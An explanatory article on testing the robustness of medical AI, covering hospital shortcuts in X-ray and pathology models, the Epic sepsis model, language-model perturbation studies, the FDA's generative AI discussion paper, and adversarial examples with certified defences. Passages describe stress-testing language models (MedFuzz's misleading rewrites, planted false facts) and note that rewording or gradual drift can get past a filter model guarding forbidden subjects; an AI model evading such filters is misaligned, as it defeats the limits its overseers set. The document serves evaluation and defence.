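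A network could apply the rule because it could recognise the hospital. The researchers trained a second network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have prevented this, because when the researchers divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

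A feature like this is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia frequency between the hospitals made the network use this shortcut. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

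| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the disease frequencies were equal, the internal and external results almost agreed. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did internally and the worse it did in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the original fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because the design held the other differences between the hospitals constant.

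Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the results there are uncertain. Pooling the data helped, though far less than the internal test suggested. The original pooled network did better in Indiana than the networks trained at a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

Every kind of shift was probably present. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because the software that read its reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not determine how much each difference contributed.

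### COVID-19 and shortcuts that travel

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older NIH images. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

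They then trained networks on the Spanish images, which seemed safer because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. These networks also did well on internal tests and badly on the other dataset. The uninfected patients had all come from one hospital and the infected ones from several, in different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the fall in performance. Simpler networks did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs, which would change how the labels relate to the images. When the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained.

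To find the shortcuts, the researchers used heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. The maps often highlighted the left-or-right markers. The researchers then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size had much less effect. The published figures describe one pair of images, so they show that a marker can dominate the answer but not how often it does.

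An external test can miss a shortcut that also exists at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can gain accuracy from sex alone and pass the external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with pneumothorax, or air around the lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax. It could then do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need it most.

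Developers can look for some shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate infected from uninfected patients in a dataset, its property is a possible shortcut. The detectors flagged both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the source of DeGrave's Spanish COVID-19 images, so passing the sharpness and contrast tests does not rule out other shortcuts.

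### Pathology slides and the medical centre

Tissue slides also look different from one laboratory to another. The Camelyon17 benchmark tests whether an algorithm can find breast cancer that has spread, using lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues included a version of it in *WILDS* (2021), a collection of tests for distribution shift. They trained a standard neural network on small image patches from three of the hospitals. It was right on 93% of new patches from those hospitals, 85% from a fourth and 70% from the fifth. Half of the patches from each hospital show tumour, so disease frequency can't explain the fall. But the researchers chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive, so the result from the fourth may be closer to what a typical new hospital would see.

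More recent work looks at pathology foundation models, which turn each patch into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train small classifiers on the embeddings. *HERO* (2026) points out that if the embeddings contain the centre's signature, every classifier built on them inherits it.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this for ten models. They used 2,000 patches from five centres and five types of cancer. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and calculated

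robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

with both counts added up over all patches. If an average of 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. The lowest-scoring models included Phikon-v2, with 0.74. A simple classifier could tell from Phikon-v2's embeddings which centre a patch came from with 99.3% accuracy, but which cancer type with only 83%.

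Like the focus group's draft measure, the index can give a high score to a model that is useless for diagnosis. In this dataset, two randomly chosen patches have the same cancer type about 21% of the time and come from the same centre about 21% of the time. A model that produced random numbers would therefore score about 1, higher than nine of the ten real models. The index should be reported with accuracy, as de Jong and colleagues do.

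Their classifier gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, so they also checked which neighbours caused the mistakes. They did this for the two cancer types with slides from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of the wrong-type neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest wrong-type neighbours did. The task was artificial, since the patches showed ordinary tissue and pathologists rarely need help telling breast tissue from colon tissue.

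*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint, describes PathoROB, a larger benchmark that covers 20 models and 34 centres and includes tumour detection. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the centre could be identified from the embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised index with a maximum of 1, as *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports from the preprint. Models trained on more data tended to do better.

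A model can encode which centre an image came from without using that information in its predictions. In Zech's balanced training set, the hospital was just as recognisable as before, but recognising it didn't help to predict pneumonia. Harm arises when a classifier's training slides link a centre to a diagnosis. In one PathoROB test, a classifier whose training slides from one hospital showed mostly healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. Public data can contain such links by design. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, each source code stands for one institution and one cancer type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026), so a model that recognises the source can infer the cancer type from it.

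Correcting the stain colours or the embeddings reduced such errors in the PathoROB tests but did not eliminate them. Other groups now retrain the models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten of them and uses PathoROB to check the results. Aignostics, a company that helped create PathoROB, also uses it to promote its own model, so comparisons by other groups are welcome. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a different measure, which ranked 20 models similarly across three datasets.

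*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, published in February 2026, reports more favourable results. It tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours with deliberately varied stains and scanners. Several foundation models handled this variation fairly well, especially after training that included a few slides with varied stains. The experiment didn't vary the patients or the link between centre and diagnosis, so it doesn't contradict PathoROB. Most published measurements concern small patches, and *HERO* calls for tests at several institutions that use whole slides to predict patients' outcomes.

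### A sepsis alarm in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

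Researchers applied Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It therefore found 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

Sepsis has no single definitive test, and one likely reason for the gap is that Epic's developers defined its onset differently from the Michigan researchers. The model's inputs may be a bigger problem. They included doctors' orders, such as those for antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Like the chest tube, the order helps predict the label, but a prediction that relies on it comes too late to help the patient.

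Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), also with Michigan patients. The model's AUC was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. An external validation without accounting for timing would have missed this, so a test set should contain only information that was available when the prediction could still have changed the treatment.

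STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The Michigan figures for the original model therefore can't be assumed to apply to the new one. After local training, two hospitals with the same version may also be using different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence for the other.

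### How much evidence exists

Published external validation is rare. Marconi and Cabitza searched nine leading medical informatics journals for articles on machine learning from 2010 to 2023. Only 239 of the articles (3.7%) mentioned external validation, and 232 of those appeared in the last five years of the period. Marconi and Cabitza looked for a few phrases such as "external validation" in titles, abstracts and keywords, so they would have missed an article that described a test "at a second hospital". The 3.7% is also a share of all the machine learning articles, including those that present no new model. The share among new diagnostic systems may well be higher, but external validation is probably still not the norm.

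Evidence that devices help patients is even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) counted the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and searched a trial registry and PubMed, a database of medical literature, for related trials and publications.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
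|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial follows patients from the moment the device comes into use, so the count doesn't show how many devices were externally validated on stored data. It also leaves out tests that companies gave the FDA but never published. Lunde attributes the gap partly to the FDA's clearance route, which lets a company get a device cleared by showing that it resembles one already on the market, and partly to the cost of trials at several hospitals.

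### Before release or at every site

Marconi and Cabitza argue that external validation should become a standard for publication instead of being left to researchers' discretion. A test before release can find a shortcut while the developer can still retrain the model, and all the hospitals that might buy the model can use the results of one good test. Hundreds of hospitals took on a risk with the sepsis model that a published test at a few of them could have revealed.

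Others doubt that good results at one hospital show much about how a model will perform at another. Eric Oermann, senior author on the pneumonia study, told AuntMinnie that nobody should trust an algorithm without validating it on local data (Ridley, *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?*, 2018). Youssef, Pencina and colleagues went further in a 2023 article titled *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Scanners, patients and treatment habits differ between hospitals and change over time, so a single test elsewhere can be irrelevant or out of date by the time a hospital installs the model.

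In *The Challenge Dataset*, a 2022 preprint, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tested an AI tool on 410 chest X-rays that they selected at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. The X-rays included rare and dangerous findings. Sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points lower than the developer had reported, and specificity was 10.5 points lower. On critical findings, sensitivity was 43.4 points lower. The missed findings included air in the middle of the chest, which can be an emergency.

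Collecting the images was manageable, since the group estimates that about 400 of its 40,000 yearly X-rays are enough. But Sanayei and colleagues also say that most hospitals lack the staff and data to build a large local test set. With a small set, results for rare diseases are very uncertain, and a hospital that finds a fault usually can't repair the model. Liu and colleagues would therefore divide the work between developers, who can change the algorithm, and users, who can change the conditions in which it runs, for example by excluding a type of scanner.

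The case for replacing external validation altogether with local testing is weak, because a hospital's own data can contain the shortcut. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). A local test that mixed the two departments would therefore have given a higher score to a model that recognised the machine. The hospital could avoid this by calculating the AUC separately for each department, but it would have to know about the difference between the machines. Zech and colleagues noticed it only when they looked through the images by hand.

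## Testing when the input is text

Many clinical algorithms read text, such as referral letters, nurses' notes and messages from patients. Most new ones use a large language model, a program trained on huge collections of writing to continue a text word by word, which lets it answer questions and draft reports.

The number of characters or words changed in a text is a poor guide to whether the correct answer should change. A tester can add a little blur to an image and know that the tumour is still there, but a small edit to a text can change its meaning. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" turns a reassuring message into a possible emergency, and deleting "0." from "0.5 mg" multiplies the dose by ten. Conversely, "I get out of breath on the stairs" and "Climbing to the second floor leaves me gasping" describe the same symptom with hardly a word in common.

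### Changes that preserve the meaning

A change to a text is meaning-preserving for a given task if qualified readers would take the same relevant clinical facts from both versions. The definition has to name the task because the same change can matter for one task and not for another. Typing errors don't matter in a question about hay fever, but they may be a sign of a stroke in a message from someone who could write normally an hour ago. Hedging can also matter, since a doctor may reasonably treat "I think I may have had some chest pain" differently from the more certain "I had chest pain".

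A simple rule can usually settle whether extra spaces or lower-case letters change a text's meaning, but clinicians have to judge rewordings. Several clinicians can answer the medical question for each version without knowing which is the original, and the tester drops the pairs that led them to different answers. Clinicians also disagree about identical texts, so some pairs should contain the same text twice. If reviewers disagree on 8% of identical pairs and 10% of reworded ones, the rewording accounts for only about two points of the disagreement. A language model can write the rewordings cheaply, but it may drop a negation or add a symptom, so people still need to check them.

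Some changes should alter the answer, and others should make the algorithm ask for more information:

| Change | Example | What a good algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "chset pain since this morning" | Gives the same advice |
| Rewording | "gasping" for "out of breath" | Gives the same advice |
| Irrelevant detail | "I was watching the news when it started" | Gives the same advice |
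| Reversal | "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain" | Changes its advice |
| False fact | A result from a blood test that doesn't exist | Questions the result |
| Missing input | "See attached image", with no image | Points out that it is missing |

A program that tells every patient to see a doctor would get a perfect score on tests that only use meaning-preserving changes, much as the classifier that always answers "no cancer" did on the draft measure of robustness. The program fails once the tests also include changes that reverse the meaning.

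### Tone, typing errors and stray details

Testers can alter a text's characters (typing errors), words (substitutions) or sentences (changes of style), according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), an article on European robustness standards. In *The medium is the message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made such changes to patient messages, adding typing errors and extra spaces, making the tone uncertain or dramatic, and removing or swapping signs of the patient's gender. They then asked four models, including OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. The models recommended managing at home more often after the changes.

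When rewording the input changes a model's advice, the direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose the advice changes for 60 of 1,000 patients, a flip rate of 6%. If 30 changes go each way, the number of patients told to come in stays the same. If 50 patients are switched to staying at home and 10 to coming in, the flip rate is still 6%, but 40 fewer patients are told to come in.

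*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) makes it possible to compare how models and doctors react to the same changes in the text. If doctors also change their decisions, the new wording may contain clinical information after all, or the doctors may share the model's bias. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how a patient's framing of a question can affect the answer. A patient who asks for confirmation that a treatment works should get the same medical facts as one who asks whether it works.

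Irrelevant details are a harder test because they add facts. In *MedFuzz* (2024), Ness, Matton and colleagues had one language model rewrite medical exam questions to mislead another. It added patient details, such as income or background, that should not affect the correct answer. If the second model still answered correctly, the first tried again. The method showed that high exam scores could depend on how tidily exam questions are written. Neither this method nor the search for the worst image settings in *CoDA* shows how often ordinary inputs would cause errors.

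Researchers can test whether a model will contradict its input by planting a false detail in it. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues put one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease into each of a series of short case descriptions. The models, which included GPT-4o from 2024, often accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it. Instructing them to use only validated information made this less frequent but did not stop it. Similar mistakes could arise in a hospital when someone copies a wrong entry from one note to the next.

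A newer paper, *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), tests seven models, including GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models performed similarly on clean case descriptions. They extracted between 92.5% and 95% of the relevant information, and five of the seven answered 39 of 40 questions about clinical priorities correctly. The researchers then added noise to the cases and scored the models on an index that combines how much relevant information a model extracts, how much irrelevant information it leaves out and how concise it is. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 4.98, a 7.8-fold difference.

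This is weaker evidence of hidden danger than it appears. A score of 39 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%, so the test without noise could hardly have distinguished the models. The researchers also compared accuracy on the priority questions without noise with a different measure, on a different task, with noise. A robustness claim needs the same measure before and after the change. Some models may be wordier than others with or without noise, and a long answer that contains every important fact is less dangerous than a short one that omits a drug allergy.

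### Answer options and missing images

Developers often quote their models' scores on multiple-choice medical exams. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) examined how much those scores depend on the exam format. Their questions came from collections based on the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, and each paired a short case description with one or more images. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with and without the images.

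| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

A small loss of accuracy without the images isn't necessarily a fault, because the case description alone may be enough to answer the question. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would give about 35 correct answers (20%), but GPT-5 got 66 right (37.7%) without the images, far more than luck would explain.

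To find out where the extra correct answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. Many of these questions contained little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the original options were almost the only clue. The model may have memorized them from its training data, since many such questions are online, or learned which diagnosis tends to be correct when certain options appear together. With the images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

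GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. A doctor who received a request without its scan would also refuse, yet ranking by accuracy places a model that guesses far higher. The instructions also encouraged guessing by telling the models to reply only with one of the options. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. A person guessing at random among the other options would gain five points, because the chance of being right rises from one in five to one in four. The models therefore seem to have ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer.

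When the answer options were reordered, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32%, or ten fewer correct answers out of 175. With images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, or eight more correct answers. Gu and colleagues suggest that the rise may be due to chance. The fall may be too, but it is more convincing because accuracy fell in every model they tested this way.

For 40 questions, the researchers also replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Having radiologists answer both versions would show how much of the fall is due to difficulty.

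These models now have successors, so the percentages no longer describe the best available systems. A hospital can reuse the tests, preferably with its own unpublished cases, which a model can't have memorised.

### Repeated runs and changed wording

A language model can also give different answers to the same message. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random. Developers can make the software always choose the most probable word, but small rounding differences between computations can still change the text. A tester who runs each version of a message only once can't tell whether a change in the answer comes from the wording or from this instability.

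Running each version of a message several times separates the effect of rewording from random variation between runs. Suppose a model advises patients either to see a doctor or to stay at home. The tester runs four messages ten times each in their original wording and ten times each in a rewording that keeps the meaning. The figures are invented.

| Message | "See a doctor", original | "See a doctor", reworded | Disagreement between versions | Disagreement within a version | Effect of wording |
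|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| C | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| D | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 42% | 33% | 9 points |

Let p be the probability of "see a doctor" for the original and q the probability for the rewording. One run of each version gives different answers with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

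For message D, where p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, a run of the original and a run of the rewording disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), or 18%, and two runs of the rewording disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), or 48%. The average of these two is 33%, and subtracting it from 42% leaves 9 percentage points. This difference always equals (p − q)², so it is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference.

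If each version is run only once, messages B and C could both show a single flip in the advice, even though the advice for B is a coin toss whatever the patient writes and the advice for C depends entirely on the wording. Running the model 11 times and taking the majority answer would raise the share of "see a doctor" for D's rewording from 60% to about 75%. The advice for B would still be 50/50, and C's two versions would still get opposite advice despite having the same meaning.

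The table treats the observed shares as exact, but ten runs are too few for a case like D. Even if the wording had no effect, a gap of 9 to 6 or wider would occur about 30% of the time. The tester can use more runs or, usually better, more messages.

### Limits on free text

A hospital can avoid some of these errors by restricting what people may enter. For a heart trace, a device can count the readings and refuse any recording with fewer than 250 per second. Such a rule is harder to set for text, because few properties of a text are both as easy to check and as relevant to the answer.

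A length limit is easy to enforce and prevents very long notes, in which a model may overlook a detail, but a five-word message can still be ambiguous. Software can usually identify the language, though it may be less reliable for short messages or ones that mix two languages. Required fields make the patient enter an age and a list of medicines. The form can reject an age of 430, but it can't detect that a father has entered his own age instead of his daughter's.

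Rules that exclude certain questions are the hardest to enforce because applying them depends on what the text means. Suppose an algorithm must not advise on doses for children. The question "My daughter has a fever, how much of my paracetamol can she have?" contains neither "child" nor "dose", so a list of forbidden words would miss it. It also doesn't give the daughter's age, so she may be an adult, in which case the question is allowed. A second language model could act as a filter, but rewording can mislead it too. If 200 of 10,000 messages break the rule and the filter catches 95% of them, 10 get through. If it also blocks 2% of the other 9,800, it stops 196 permitted messages. In a conversation, each message may be acceptable by itself while the discussion gradually moves to a forbidden subject.

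Developers can also limit what the text can influence. In December 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that combines a conversation with a fixed medical protocol, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In such a design, the language model collects the facts and ordinary software applies the rules, so the developer can test the rules on bounded values. The model can still misread a value, for example by mistaking yesterday's blood sugar for today's. Asking the patient to confirm the values would catch some of these mistakes.

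### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce new text, images or other content. The FDA said the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for tests on a representative sample to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggests instead testing the devices' competence roughly as medicine tests doctors, who qualify without having seen every possible case.

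Testing before release would have two parts. The first is benchmarking, in which the device's maker runs it through standard tests with scoring rules and pass marks set in advance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten elements of benchmarking. One covers robustness and reproducibility, with repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of the input and long conversations. Another covers whether the device keeps to its permitted subjects under manipulation or gradual drift, and excessive refusal also counts as a failure. The people who judge the answers should be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, and the same would apply to a language model used as a judge.

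The second part, clinical confirmation, tests the device under realistic conditions. This could range from a test on stored patient inputs, to a trial run in which doctors don't see the output, to a study that follows patients. The FDA would decide how much evidence to require based on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The law firm WSGR explains that when a question has no single correct answer, the device could be compared with a panel of clinicians or with typical clinical performance.

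The tests would evaluate the finished device, because instructions, document searches and filters all affect how the underlying model answers. A good exam score for the model alone would therefore not be enough. An update by the model's developer could also invalidate earlier results, so the FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks after changes.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. The objection is that monitoring finds errors only after patients have received the advice, and only if somebody checks it. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has raised similar trade-offs before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

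She also points out that pass marks should follow from a statement of what the device must do, but the FDA's proposal does not discuss how a developer should write one for a device with varied outputs. Without such a statement, a developer could report that 4% of paraphrases change the advice, and nobody could say whether that is acceptable. That rate might be acceptable for a program that suggests hay fever remedies, but probably not for one that decides who needs an ambulance.

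None of this is policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments are due by 19 October 2026, and the agency has received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who heads the responsible FDA centre, told STAT that the goal is formal guidance.

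## Worst-case inputs and mathematical certificates

The tests described so far use changes that somebody listed in advance or that appeared in another hospital's data. A tester can also have a computer search for the small change that most harms the algorithm's performance. Such a search looks for an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make the algorithm err.

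The search needs a loss L, a number that rises as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. For an input x with the correct label y, the computer looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. Size can mean the largest change to any single reading, or it can mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If four readings change by 0.5 each, the largest change is 0.5 and the length is √(4 × 0.25), or 1.

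A typical search program calculates whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the loss. It moves every reading slightly in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, let each pixel change by at most 4 of 255 grey levels. On five sets of medical images, networks trained in the usual way got at most 0.04% of the altered images right.

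### Altered heart traces

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues searched for such changes in heart traces. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020. They targeted a type of network that had won a 2017 contest for recognising atrial fibrillation, and it classified 88% of the test traces correctly. Standard search methods added square steps that no heart would produce, so the researchers limited the search to smooth changes.

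The network changed its answer on 74% of the traces it had classified correctly before they were altered. Two doctors compared 250 altered traces with their originals and, on average, judged 246.5 of the pairs to show the same kind of rhythm. When the researchers made 1,000 random variations of one altered trace, the network misclassified all of them, so these errors are not limited to a few rare inputs.

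### Whether the worst case matters in a hospital

Balendran and colleagues object that adversarial examples don't occur in real clinical settings. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that the heart-trace researchers thought a hacker would have difficulty repeating their work on a real device. Han and colleagues mention false insurance claims and biased drug trials as motives. But this kind of fraud seems rare, and someone who can alter a stored trace may have easier ways to cheat.

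Worst-case search finds weaknesses that random noise misses. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 5,000 readings by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If noise moves every reading up or down at random by 0.001 mV, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by 0.001 × √5,000, or about 0.07 mV. If every 0.001 mV change instead pushes the total in the same harmful direction, nothing cancels and the total shifts by 5 mV. This worst-case shift is about 71 times as large as the typical shift from noise of the same size, and random testing would almost never find it.

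Mouton and colleagues also studied why networks are so fragile. They altered training images until a network misclassified each one as a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a pathologist, the new labels would have looked random. A second network trained only on these images still reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. Networks therefore learn patterns that predict the diagnosis but that people can't see and tiny changes can reverse. Networks trained to resist attacks (see the next section) also performed better on images with blur, noise and similar damage in four of the five datasets. This suggests that vulnerability to attack is partly a sign of general fragility, although the images were only 32 × 32 pixels and the damage was artificial.

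Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, prefer to measure the probability that the model stays correct under a random change drawn from a stated distribution. One network that classified 91% of clean tissue images correctly had a probability of 77% under changes in colour saturation and 40% under motion blur. A hospital worried about accidental changes can use these figures more directly than a worst case, but they depend on the chosen distribution. They also offer no protection from an attacker, who can use the one change in 10,000 that causes an error in a model scoring 99.99%.

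### Why surviving an attack proves little

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about medical images. Accuracy fell from 95% to about 25%. After special training, the model's accuracy under the same attack was 84.45%.

The 84.45% is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find harmful changes to images for which this one found none. A defence can also make the loss nearly flat around an input, so that a search that follows the slope of the loss gets stuck even though a harmful change exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had survived earlier ones.

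A certificate gives a lower limit instead. It is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input can alter the answer, including changes nobody has thought of. That distance is called the certified radius.

### Randomised smoothing

The method that Cohen and colleagues analysed turns any classifier into one with a certified radius. The developer picks a noise level σ and trains a classifier on noisy images. For a new input, software makes many copies, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and has the classifier label each copy. The most common label becomes the answer. The software also calculates pA, a cautiously low estimate of that label's probability, and pB, a cautiously high estimate for the runner-up. The certified radius, measured as length, is

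R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by working out the worst classifier that would still fit the observed probabilities. When the input moves by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the two labels, and the share of copies with the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. For the example above, this gives:

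| Distance moved | Lowest possible share with the original label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

Up to 1.16, the original label keeps its majority.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, this only shows, with 99.9% confidence, that pA is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius can reach about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes a second network that predicts the radius. The 99.9% applies to each certificate separately, so up to ten of 10,000 could be wrong on average.

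The noise also costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without any change to the image |
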